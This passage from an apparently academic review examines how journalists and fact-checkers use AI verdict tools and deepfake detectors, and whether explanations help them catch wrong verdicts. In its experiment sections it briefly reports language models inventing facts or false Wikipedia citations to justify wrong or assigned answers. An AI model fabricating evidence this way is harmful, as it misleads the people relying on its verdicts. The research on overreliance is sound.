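The lack of explanations is probably not the main barrier to adopting tools that give verdicts on written claims, because fact-checkers seem to want help with the search more than with the decision. Explanations may matter more for detectors, many of which are free and easy to use. Once a fact-checker has uploaded a video and received a score of "99.9%", cost and integration are no longer obstacles, but she still has to decide whether to believe the number.

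### Less money and more automation

Fact-checkers are making these decisions with less money. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, which had paid organisations to check posts. That year, 18.2% of the organisations in IFCN's survey lost a partnership or funding agreement with a technology platform, 45.3% reported lower revenue and 38.3% cut full-time staff. The year before, 14.9% had reported staff cuts.

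Watt and Riedlinger (2026), in *The collapse of trust in facts*, write that other platforms followed Meta in withdrawing support. They describe AI verification as one of three models competing to fill the gap, along with experts and notes written by social media users. They object that a detector gives "a confidence score with no argument behind it", which nobody can question the way they would question a fact-checker's sources.

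The share of organisations that had integrated AI rose from 30% to 53.3% in the same year that funding fell, but IFCN doesn't claim that one caused the other. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, say that organisations are adopting generative AI because fact-checking takes so many resources and is hard to expand. Fact-checkers already faced both problems when Meta was paying them. The same researchers interviewed 29 fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) and found that they saw AI systems that write notes on social media posts as support for their work, not a replacement for it.

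A lack of money can also prevent automation, since nearly half of organisations already find AI expensive. Tight budgets seem most likely to lead them to use free tools, including detectors that return little more than a score.

Staff cuts could also change how carefully fact-checkers treat those scores. Under the checking rule described earlier, if an error is as bad as losing 100 hours of work, a two-hour check is worthwhile only when the verdict is less than 98% likely to be right. If cuts make each remaining hour twice as valuable, the same error is equivalent to losing 50 hours, and the threshold falls to 96%. An explanation that shortens the check to half an hour would raise the threshold to 99%. Shrinking organisations therefore have more reason to accept unexplained verdicts, but also more to gain from explanations that make checking faster.

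## Observing journalists and fact-checkers with verification tools

Interviews and surveys easily miss how a detector influences small decisions, such as whom a fact-checker calls next. Few researchers have watched journalists work with a detector, and the most detailed study took place inside a game.

### A breaking story as a role-playing game

In *Dungeons & Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues (2024) borrowed their method from Dungeons & Dragons, in which players choose what to do and a game master tells them what happens. They put 24 American journalists into invented breaking-news stories involving videos that might be fake. The journalists chose how to check each video and whether to publish. One option was DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

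Scott Morgan was the first reporter to try an early version, which he described in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played over Zoom during the 2020 election campaign, with Sohrawardi as game master. In the game, Morgan was an editor at a large news agency, and a colleague had just shown him a tweet in which Elon Musk announced that he was leaving Tesla and named his successor.

Morgan checked the account and found it was Musk's real one. He called Tesla but couldn't reach the press office. A contact at the company knew nothing about the news but thought the successor would be a good choice. A post on the successor's account confirmed it, but that was the account's only post. Throughout, the screen showed three buttons, for publishing the story as real, publishing it as fake or publishing nothing.

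In the game, Morgan held the story and said he would tweet only that it was unverified. The retweets kept increasing, Tesla's shares fell 5%, and a new tweet from the same account blamed a hacker. If an interviewer had asked Morgan how he verifies a tweet, he might have said only that he calls the company. The game also showed what he did when nobody at the company could help.

Morgan also noticed a weakness in the method. He found it easier to be suspicious because he expected more tricks in the game. On an ordinary day, a reporter watches many videos without wondering whether they are fake, and may never think to open a detector.

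### What DeFake displayed

Sohrawardi, Seng and colleagues interviewed 11 journalists who did verification work, seven of them in North America, to design the detector described in *DeFaking Deepfakes*. The journalists cared more about accuracy than speed. Most would accept false alarms if the tool missed fewer fakes, but such a tool produces many wrong flags when fakes are rare. They also wanted the reasons behind a result, partly to include them in their articles. One asked for tools to help with his usual job of calling people and knocking on doors.

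The early design opened with a verdict and a "fakeness" percentage for the whole video, colour-coded as fake, suspicious or real. A more detailed page had timelines marking the suspicious moments, and showed the most suspicious faces and the likely method of manipulation. The design called for five kinds of analysis, to detect flaws within single frames, inconsistencies between frames, manipulated audio, sound that didn't match the picture, and a speaker who didn't behave like the person they appeared to be.

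DeFake therefore offered more than an unexplained verdict, but a journalist in a hurry could stop reading at the percentage. The researchers had put the simple result first to avoid distracting people with detail.

### When journalists used the detector

According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, participants usually began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and tended to turn to the detector when they hit an obstacle or ran short of time. A journalist who has already made her calls can compare the detector's result with what she learned, but she needs the detector most when those calls have produced nothing.

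*What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that some journalists relied too much on a deepfake detector. This was most likely when other checks were inconclusive or when the detector's result matched the journalist's first instinct.

It can be reasonable for a journalist to become more confident when a detector confirms her hunch. If she thinks a video has a 50% chance of being fake, a flag from the earlier hypothetical detector, with its 5% error rate, should make her 95% sure that it is. This assumes the detector's false alarms are unrelated to whatever made her suspicious.

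With poor-quality video, they may have the same cause. The journalists in the design interviews said that low quality was one of the things that made them look harder at a video. Sohrawardi names poor lighting and heavy compression among the things that can make a detector less accurate. Suppose the hypothetical detector still catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 30% of badly compressed authentic videos. The chance that a flagged video is fake is then

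(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

The journalist may feel that she has two independent reasons to call the video fake, even though both result from compression. Poor-quality video is common, and WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, argues that detectors must handle the formats and resolutions in which people usually share media online.

When the detector contradicted their other checks, participants often became less certain. Some went back over earlier steps and began to suspect other characters in the story. This could be sensible if the detector was right, but a wrong result might lead a journalist to doubt an honest witness because of a number she had no way to question.

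A wrong verdict can do harm whether or not the journalist believes it. If it matches her hunch, she may stop checking too early. If it doesn't, she may waste time repeating checks she has already done properly. Counting only the wrong verdicts that journalists accept would miss this wasted time.

Sohrawardi and his co-authors concluded that detectors need better explanations and that developers should be cautious about releasing these tools. An explanation could be especially helpful when a detector's verdict conflicts with a journalist's other evidence. If the tool showed that it had flagged a video because of a few blurred seconds, a journalist with a good witness could reasonably give the verdict less weight. But an explanation might also make a wrong verdict more convincing, and researchers can only find out which happens by giving some people the explanation and others just the verdict.

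The university reported that "a few" of the 24 journalists relied on the tool too much. If that meant three, the true share among similar journalists could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The observers had built the tool, which may have made participants more willing to try it or more polite about it. But their role also makes the evidence of overreliance a little more credible, since developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own product's problems.

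### Deadlines, important stories and Bangladesh

The researchers later used the same method with journalists in Bangladesh. There were 11 of them, according to *Towards an All in One Media Forensics Tool* (2025), CSIRO's announcement of a talk by team member Matthew Wright. Across the two countries, use of the detector depended on time pressure, the importance of the story and whether there was explicit suspicion about the video. The team found both automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine produces, and confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

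The American participants checked videos more thoroughly when the story could have a large social or political impact. This fits the checking rule from earlier, since an error in an important story does more harm. A deadline discourages checking because each hour is harder to spare. Breaking news often combines an important story with a tight deadline, so journalists are most tempted to accept the detector's verdict when they have the most reason to check it carefully.

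Journalists can also get into trouble when they publish nothing. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which a school principal near Baltimore appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local outlets reported that nobody had verified the clip. Many reporters still went to the area for interviews. CJR argues that they amplified the allegation against the principal, who received death threats.

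The recording was a fake an employee had made with a voice-cloning program. The police consulted two forensic experts and the FBI to establish this. The usual first step, calling the person concerned, had produced a truthful denial, but a guilty man would probably have denied it too. In a case like this, a reporter has good reason to want a detector, even one that doesn't explain its verdicts, but she has little other evidence she could use to tell if it is wrong.

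The Bangladeshi group is welcome evidence from outside North America and Europe, but 11 people are too few to show whether journalists there rely on detectors more or less than American journalists do. Participants also couldn't lose a job or a source by getting the answer wrong, however realistic the game's deadlines felt.

### Trust in tools made in-house

Fact-checking organisations can better understand how their software works if they build it themselves. *Fact-Checking Automation* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024) reports a year-long study of two organisations that had done so, Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre in North Carolina. The researchers followed both organisations' publications, spent time in one of the newsrooms and interviewed five project leaders and engineers.

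They found only a handful of organisations that continuously used automation to check political speech, all with tools they had developed themselves or with partners. Full Fact had tried outside models, but these were less accurate than their makers had promised. David Corney, a data scientist there, said a model with 90% accuracy might have been trained only on political speech from an election campaign and would be little use on random Facebook pages.

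At Full Fact, fact-checkers worked with the engineers from the beginning, and journalists labelled the examples used to train the software. If a tool made a strange mistake, they could ask the engineers about it. They also knew a good deal about the training data and testing. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the same information about outside tools. These reasons for trust don't require the software to explain individual results.

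Duke's developers did not trust their own software, Squash, to give verdicts by itself. Squash was meant to correct politicians during live debates. It turned speech into text, picked out factual claims, searched for earlier fact-checks of the same claims and put a summary on the screen within seconds, after a journalist had approved it. The search sometimes found the wrong fact-check because it gave too much weight to a word or number that was not central to the claim.

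Squash's builders knew exactly how it worked, and this led them to experiment with Gardener, a tool that offered a journalist three possible matches and let her choose. Gardener made the system slower. Mark Stencel, the lab's co-director, said that people were "in a better position to say whether it's a good or bad match". The team also decided to call the results "related" fact-checks, because a politician might use nearly the same words to say something slightly different.

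Full Fact had software that could check a claim against official statistics and indicate whether it was true, but Corney stressed that most claims need a nuanced explanation from a person. Kate Wilkinson, the product director, said adoption was also difficult because journalists on deadline don't want to learn a tool that will slow them down at first.

Before 2019, Full Fact found about 100 checkable claims a day, and by the time of the interviews its software was reviewing about 100,000. The second figure measures how much the software processes and is weak evidence of how much fact-checkers rely on it.

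Larraz and colleagues also found few figures on how the tools affected daily work. Their interviewees were responsible for the projects, and Full Fact hoped to sell its tools to other organisations, so both had reasons to present the tools favourably. The study is good evidence of why organisations build software, but it doesn't show how often ordinary fact-checkers accept or reject its output.

### How readers check an AI verdict

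In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded these choices in much more detail, though their 22 participants were not professional fact-checkers. The participants thought aloud while they checked an article about the film industry against a dataset of 1,724 films. The researchers had written the article to include three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle.

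Participants used a browser extension called FYI, which had four tools they could use in any order. One, Auto Check, analysed the data and returned a verdict with a confidence score, a chart and written reasons. The others were a chatbot, a table of the films and a program for drawing charts.

Thirteen of the 22 participants let the AI start and then decided for themselves. Agreement between tools shaped trust for 12 participants, and visible reasoning shaped it for six. Participants opened the chart builder 55 times after Auto Check had given its verdict. One said of switching tools, "It's not abandoning, it's more about reinforcing the claim". Some fact-checkers similarly run a video through several detectors.

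A chart the participant built herself tested Auto Check's verdict better than the chatbot's agreement did, because the chatbot's answer came from another AI analysis of the same data. One person who had been starting with the AI switched mainly to charts after Auto Check gave a wrong verdict. A journalist using a deepfake detector has no equivalent of the chart builder, so she may never find out that a verdict was wrong.

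Having a way to check did not help everyone. One participant found drawing charts "too much of a mental task" and avoided it. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues observed that people who avoided charts had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

All this checking may not have produced the right answers. Of the claims they judged, participants marked 71% as "verified", although only three of the six planted claims were true. Seven of the 22 participants never chose "misleading". These figures don't give an error rate, because participants chose which claims to check and some checked others in the article. But their average confidence was 6.35 out of 7, which seems high for people who may have overlooked some misleading claims.

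The participants were young, well educated and mostly experienced with charts and AI, so they don't represent the general public either. They also had the right dataset from the start. Professionals often spend most of their time looking for it, and may then have to decide whether to trust it.

### Reviewing an agent's work

AI agents can now do much of that search. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an agent he built to check photographs, drawing on about eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers. After tuning it on a couple of hundred examples, he ran it overnight on 82 new photos from the social network X. He called the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

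One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. This ruled out the 2004 date. The agent also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, so they could not have gone shopping together in 2005 either. It concluded that the scene was fabricated, and cited distorted lettering on the boxes as a sign of AI generation.

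Another photo showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress. The agent found the original, taken on a film set in Melbourne, which showed him in a T-shirt and a miniskirt. It cited the same piece of paper in his hand and a matching car and truck in the background. A fact-checker could put the two photos side by side, confirm this in a minute and publish the comparison.

Caulfield's agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies' AI tools add to their images, so he checked a couple of the photos by hand, which took about 30 seconds. For a picture of President Kennedy in a back brace, the check showed that somebody had made or edited the image with AI, but not which part. The agent's report added that Kennedy did wear a brace and linked to a different photograph of him in one. Together, the watermark verdict and the agent's research gave a fact-checker what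 she would need for an article.

In these examples, the agent met most of the demands that fact-checkers made in interviews, because it gave its sources and explained how they supported its conclusion. Caulfield expects every fact-checker to be supervising this kind of work by the middle of 2027. He also says that people need to validate the results. If each of the 82 reports had five links and each link took a minute to check, a fact-checker would need almost seven hours.

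She would probably be tempted to check the first dozen carefully and skim the rest. That might be a reasonable use of her time if all 12 were correct, but the error rate could still be more than 20%. Caulfield does not say how many of the 82 verdicts were right, and he was reviewing a system he had built himself.

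## Controlled experiments: verdicts with and without explanations

Testing whether an explanation would stop a journalist from accepting a wrong verdict requires an experiment in which similar people get the same verdicts, some of them wrong, and only some people get explanations. Several teams have run experiments along these lines, but almost all their participants were members of the public. The main exception is an experiment whose participants included 27 journalists.

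### Ratings, highlights and written reasons

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge eight news articles about crime, gender and the environment. The articles came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, so the researchers knew which were true. Participants rated how true each article was from 0 to 100%, saw an AI system's rating, and then rated the article again. The researchers simulated the AI's ratings and made them wrong for two of the eight articles, one true and one fake.

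Everyone saw the article, its source, its date and the AI's rating. Each participant used one of three versions of the system.

| Version | What it added to the rating | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | Nothing | 8 or 10 |
| Highlights | Yellow marks on statements relevant to the article's truth, blue marks on emotional language, and a readability level | 9 or 7 |
| Free text | A short written explanation of the rating | 10 |

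The journalist counts are uncertain because the text of the study and its table of participants disagree, though both add up to 27.

People wrote the free-text explanations, drawing on professional fact-checks. Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what software might offer in the future. They are a best case because a language model may misread a document or cite one that doesn't support its verdict. When a rating is wrong, though, a well-written explanation may mislead people more than a clumsy one would.

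The journalists were right 88% of the time on their own and 89% with the AI, while the laypeople improved from 73% to 82%. The AI itself was right on six of the eight articles, or 75%. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that free-text explanations improved laypeople's performance, but that none of the versions made a difference to the journalists.

The journalists had little room to improve, because at 88% accuracy they got only about one article in eight wrong, and the adviser was less accurate than they were. The 27 journalists made 216 judgements, so the rise from 88% to 89% amounts to about two judgements. A real benefit from explanations could easily have gone unnoticed in groups of ten or fewer.

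The finding about laypeople is also uncertain. For each version, the researchers tested whether journalists were more accurate than laypeople. They found a significant difference with highlights but not with free text, and took this as a sign that free text had brought laypeople close to the experts. But the difference was not quite significant with the rating alone either (*p* = 0.06), and with only ten journalists to compare with 132 laypeople, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

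### How far the wrong ratings moved people

To measure reliance, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how far each person moved towards the AI. If *R*₁ is the person's first rating, *R*₂ is the second and *A* is the AI's rating, then

AI preference = (*R*₂ − *R*₁) / (*A* − *R*₁)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A journalist who first rates an article 30% true, sees the AI's 80% and changes her rating to 55% has moved halfway, so her preference is 0.5.

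Both groups moved less towards the AI when it was wrong, and the journalists were more selective. The journalists' preference was 1.22 standard deviations lower for articles the AI got wrong than for those it correctly rated "rather fake", while the laypeople's was 0.65 lower. Even so, both groups became less accurate on the wrongly rated articles after seeing the AI's output.

The experiment probably understates how often people accept wrong ratings. The researchers chose a clearly true article and a clearly fake one for the wrong ratings so that participants could spot the errors. A real system is more likely to make errors on difficult articles, where people also have the most trouble noticing them. Each participant saw only two wrong ratings, so each version produced only 14 to 20 journalist judgements of them. If journalists had accepted four of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere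 from 6% to 44%.

The explanations barely changed the journalists' accuracy, but the journalists found both explained versions significantly more useful than the rating alone. In the final questionnaire, they also reported trusting the explained versions more. From a survey alone, researchers would have concluded that the explanations helped.

### A second analysis of the same experiment

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) appears to reanalyse the data from the earlier study. It reports 600 participants and 167 exclusions, which leaves 433, and it gives the ages and education of 433 people. But it analyses only 406, a group it describes as including journalists. In the earlier study, 406 was the number of laypeople alone. The demographic figures in the two studies match, and so do several test results that the earlier study reported for laypeople only. *Effective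 transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a summary from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, also links the work to the earlier experiment. The 2025 results therefore can't count as a replication.

With free text, the median accuracy of both journalists and laypeople was higher than with the other versions, but individual scores varied more. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that the version made no difference to journalists, because there were so few journalists and articles. If each person's score is the share of eight articles judged correctly, one more correct answer adds 12.5 percentage points, so the median of ten such scores can jump when one or two people get one more article right.

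The wider spread could matter to an editor even if the average improved. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that free text left more room for interpretation, so two fact-checkers might reach different conclusions from the same explanation.

They also warn that explanations can make people overconfident, but they did not report a measure of confidence. The warning seems to rest on the earlier finding that people followed wrong ratings. This is evidence of overreliance rather than overconfidence, because people can follow a rating without feeling sure of it.

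At the end of the experiment, participants were asked an open question about what else they would like to see. About 20% of those who saw only the rating wanted to know how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% of those given highlights and 8% of those given free text. This is better evidence of demand than most interviews provide, because the question didn't suggest explanations as an answer. But about four in five people who saw only the rating didn't ask for an explanation. The group sizes suggest that all these participants were laypeople.

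### Verdicts with the evidence within reach

Warren and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment, the source of the windmill example, to test explanations more directly. They had 208 laypeople judge eight claims each. The AI's verdict was right on four claims and wrong on four, and its certainty was above 50% for half of the claims and below 50% for the other half. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

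One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The gap in the last column is how much more often people accepted correct verdicts than wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and percentage | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
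| With verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| With uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The gap between how often people accept correct verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones widens if explanations help them tell the two apart. It stays about the same if explanations only make people more trusting, because they then accept more of both. Here the largest and smallest gaps differ by less than three points.

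A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In each group, about 70 people judged four correct and four wrong verdicts, or roughly 280 judgements of each kind. If every judgement were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two gaps would be about 11 points. The uncertainty explanations widened the gap by two points, so their true effect could be anything from narrowing it by nine points to widening it by 13. In their own tests, Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on acceptance, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The experiment rules out a very large improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

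The certainty percentage had a clearer influence. Participants accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the design so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct. Participants could not have known this from eight claims, and a fact-checker with a new detector would be in much the same position.

All participants could open the two documents the AI had used, so those without an explanation could still check the verdict against the evidence. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Among those shown only the verdict and percentage, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations. The group without explanations was about as good as the others at telling right verdicts from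 wrong ones.

The explanations may therefore have reduced how much people had to read without making them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Their direct quotes from the evidence could have made errors easier to find. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Participants rated the verdict explanations more useful than the percentage alone (5.1 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more confident in their decisions.

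Warren and colleagues first tested the task on a few people who thought aloud, with no time limit and a simple choice between true and false. These participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers added the time limit and changed the question to draw attention back to the system. Before those changes, participants had behaved roughly as fact-checkers say they would, treating the machine's verdict as less important than the sources.

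Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also accepted its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But the published correlations within each of the three groups are negative. These results are hard to reconcile because the groups had similar levels of trust and similar acceptance rates, so at least one set of figures may have the wrong sign.

### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

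An earlier experiment found much more overreliance. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, aiming to fool readers. The AI verdicts came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and were right 78% of the time.

The participants were in five groups of 16. One group had no help, and another saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw an explanation that included the AI's verdict, and a fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

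| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted about 65% of its verdicts and did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, which suggests they hadn't noticed a problem. Some wrote that the explanation was convincing because it quoted Wikipedia, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

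Participants who caught an error often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The AI called it false, then reported that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim", one participant noted. Current models give fewer wrong verdicts and rarely contradict themselves so plainly, so readers will have fewer such clues for catching the errors that remain.

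Overall, people with explanations were right 74% of the time and people with paragraphs 73%, but the explanations took one minute per claim and the paragraphs two and a half. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. If *q* is the AI's accuracy, and people's responses stay the same, the two are equally good when

0.87*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) = 0.79*q* + 0.54(1 − *q*)

This gives a *q* of about 70%. With a more accurate AI, people with explanations would make fewer mistakes on average than people with the paragraphs. But anyone who had copied every verdict in this experiment would have been right about 78% of the time, more often than the people who read the explanations and decided for themselves. An explanation that doesn't help people recognise the AI's errors can leave them less accurate than if they had accepted every verdict.

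Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, so people judged more claims correctly when the AI was wrong. But they lost the benefit of its correct verdicts, because they had to choose between two confident arguments. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. Asked to defend it, the AI stated that he ranked third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". Miller's proposal to give evidence for and against each answer has the weakness that a system that must argue for both sides may invent the evidence for one of them.

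Si and colleagues did not include a group that saw only a verdict, so their experiment can't show whether the written reasons misled people or whether the word "false" alone would have misled just as many.

### More willingness to accept any answer

Irons and colleagues had people check AI-extracted answers against news articles, but their experiment has the same limitation because everyone received some supporting material. The 162 participants were in three groups of 54. Those with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, those with three relevant paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those with an AI-written explanation accepted 86.5%. Only about 70% of the answers were correct, so the last group must have accepted many wrong ones.

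The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many. Let *H* be the share of correct answers that people accepted and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then

acceptance = 0.7*H* + 0.3*F*

accuracy = 0.7*H* + 0.3(1 − *F*)

Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. Solving the equations for *F*, the share of errors people accepted, gives about 26%, 19% and 60%, respectively. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers. Measuring only overall accuracy would have hidden that people accepted errors about three times as often with explanations as with paragraphs.

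The effect was stronger for answers that combined several parts of the article, such as its main findings, than for simple facts such as a location. Most disputed claims are closer to the first kind. The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 with the full article, but people trusted the explanations themselves no more than they trusted the article or the paragraphs. The instructions described each explanation as a check by a different AI, so participants may have treated it as a second opinion.

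### Trust in flags on social media posts

Most people will see automated verdicts as labels on social media posts, where they don't have to decide anything. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 291 American adults. Some participants believed an AI had checked the posts, and others believed people had. The label came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no reason, which the researchers called the black-box version.

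On average, people trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, according to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), an account from Pennsylvania State University, where much of the team works. Participants thought machines were more objective and precise than people but lacked human judgement, and these beliefs offset each other. They preferred some explanation to none.

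Participants understood the evidence better than the notes on wording. But they were also more likely to think that machines lack human judgement when the system used evidence. They seemed to think that people should weigh evidence and software should spot odd wording. Fact-checkers want evidence from a tool partly so they can weigh it themselves, and the public's reaction to labels is a poor guide to whether that would work for them.

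Liao and colleagues measured trust in the fact-checkers, so their results don't show whether explanations helped people accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked people which posts they would share when shown warnings that supposedly combined AI with the judgements of ordinary users. According to the summary in Schmitt and colleagues' 2024 study, explanations made the warnings more effective without increasing people's stated trust in them.

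### Why the results differ

The experiments that recorded whether people accepted verdicts or answers can go into one table, with skill and threshold measured as Benk and Miller measured them. A lower threshold means people accept any answer more readily, whether it is right or wrong. The figures are rough because they come from group averages, and those for Irons and colleagues also depend on the estimates above. Rows can be compared only with others from the same experiment.

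| Experiment and material | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Skill | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues: percentage | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict explanation | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Warren and colleagues: uncertainty explanation | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
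| Irons and colleagues: full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues: paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, explanations made people much more willing to say yes, but only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The verdict explanations tested by Warren and colleagues may have had a weak form of the same effect, though the difference could be due to chance. Benk and Miller had found that recommendations also made people more willing to say yes, in a very different task.

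Access to evidence probably accounts for much of the contrast. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants who received explanations could not see the article, and Si and colleagues' explanation-only group could not see the Wikipedia paragraphs. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents were one click away on the same screen. That seems to matter, because in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. When a chatbot adds links to its answer, most users may therefore still see an explanation without the evidence.

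But Si and colleagues' participants accepted 57% of wrong verdicts even when they had both the explanation and the evidence paragraphs. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they were evidently reading. The two studies differed in the amount of material. Si and colleagues provided ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, while Warren and colleagues supplied two documents, with explanations that quoted the relevant parts. Si and colleagues' claims were also harder because they had been written to mislead.

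The explanations varied in quality and purpose. Warren and colleagues edited theirs so that they referred to the evidence and explained the verdict or the certainty as intended. Irons and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to justify each answer, even when the answer was wrong, and it sometimes invented facts to do so. An experiment with one kind of explanation is weak evidence about another, and none of these experiments supports the general claim that explanations cause overreliance.

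Time limits seem less important than they first appear. Overreliance was greater in the experiment by Si and colleagues, which had no time limit, than in the one by Warren and colleagues, which gave people five minutes per claim. People with explanations chose to spend a minute per claim in Si and colleagues' experiment, and took about 25 seconds per answer in Irons and colleagues' experiment. An explanation can lead people to stop early even without time pressure.

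Participants in the three experiments also had to answer different questions. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people with doubts could choose "Do more research" without then having to do any. In the other two, people had to decide whether the claim or answer was correct. The easy way to postpone the decision probably lowered acceptance of both wrong and correct verdicts. Fact-checkers in a newsroom can also choose to do more research, but it can take them days.

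### What carries over to professionals

The acceptance rates probably don't carry over to fact-checkers. Laypeople were paid a few pounds or dollars to judge unfamiliar claims in a few minutes, while a fact-checker takes days over an article, can call an expert and has colleagues who check her work. Irons and colleagues expect that people with a professional interest in accuracy might be less inclined to accept AI-written explanations. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment were harder to mislead than the laypeople, but they were still sometimes misled, and they may not have been specialist fact-checkers.

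The risk of judging explanations by their popularity probably carries over to newsrooms. Both journalists and laypeople rated explained verdicts as more useful than unexplained ones, even in experiments where the explanations improved accuracy little or not at all. A newsroom that chooses a tool because its staff like the explanations may not get more accurate fact-checks.

Easy access to evidence also seems likely to help professionals, who already prefer to open the sources. The experiments support showing short, relevant passages next to the verdict, with the full document available for complicated claims. They provide much weaker support for a written rationale without sources. None of them tested detectors for images, audio or video, where unexplained verdicts are most common and there may be no document to open.

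None of these studies measured how many errors professional fact-checkers caught when given the same verdicts with and without explanations, on claims or media like those they handle at work. A good experiment would need at least four groups. All four would get a verdict, one with a score, one with a written rationale, one with evidence, and one with all three. A fifth group with no machine verdict would show whether the tool helped. The wrong verdicts would have to include difficult ones, and the researchers would need to record the fact-checkers' decisions and the time spent on them.

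The size of such an experiment may explain why it is missing. Suppose fact-checkers accept 30% of wrong verdicts without an explanation and 15% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

judgements of wrong verdicts in each group, roughly six to eight times as many as each version had in the experiment with 27 journalists. They would need more still if some fact-checkers are consistently more trusting than others. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, each group must judge about 1,180 verdicts to meet 118 wrong ones. At two hours per check, that is 2,360 hours of professional work for one group.

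Researchers could make the system wrong more often, but fact-checkers would soon learn to distrust it. It might be better to start with the quick decisions that fact-checkers make before an investigation, such as whether to set a video aside as probably genuine. At five minutes each, 1,180 of these decisions would take each group about 98 hours, and several organisations could share the work.

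## Tests of the verdicts and explanations themselves

In several of the experiments, researchers decided in advance how many of the AI's verdicts would be wrong. A newsroom can't choose how often a system is wrong, so it needs to know how often the verdicts are right and whether the accompanying reasons, sources and scores are accurate.

### Accuracy on new claims

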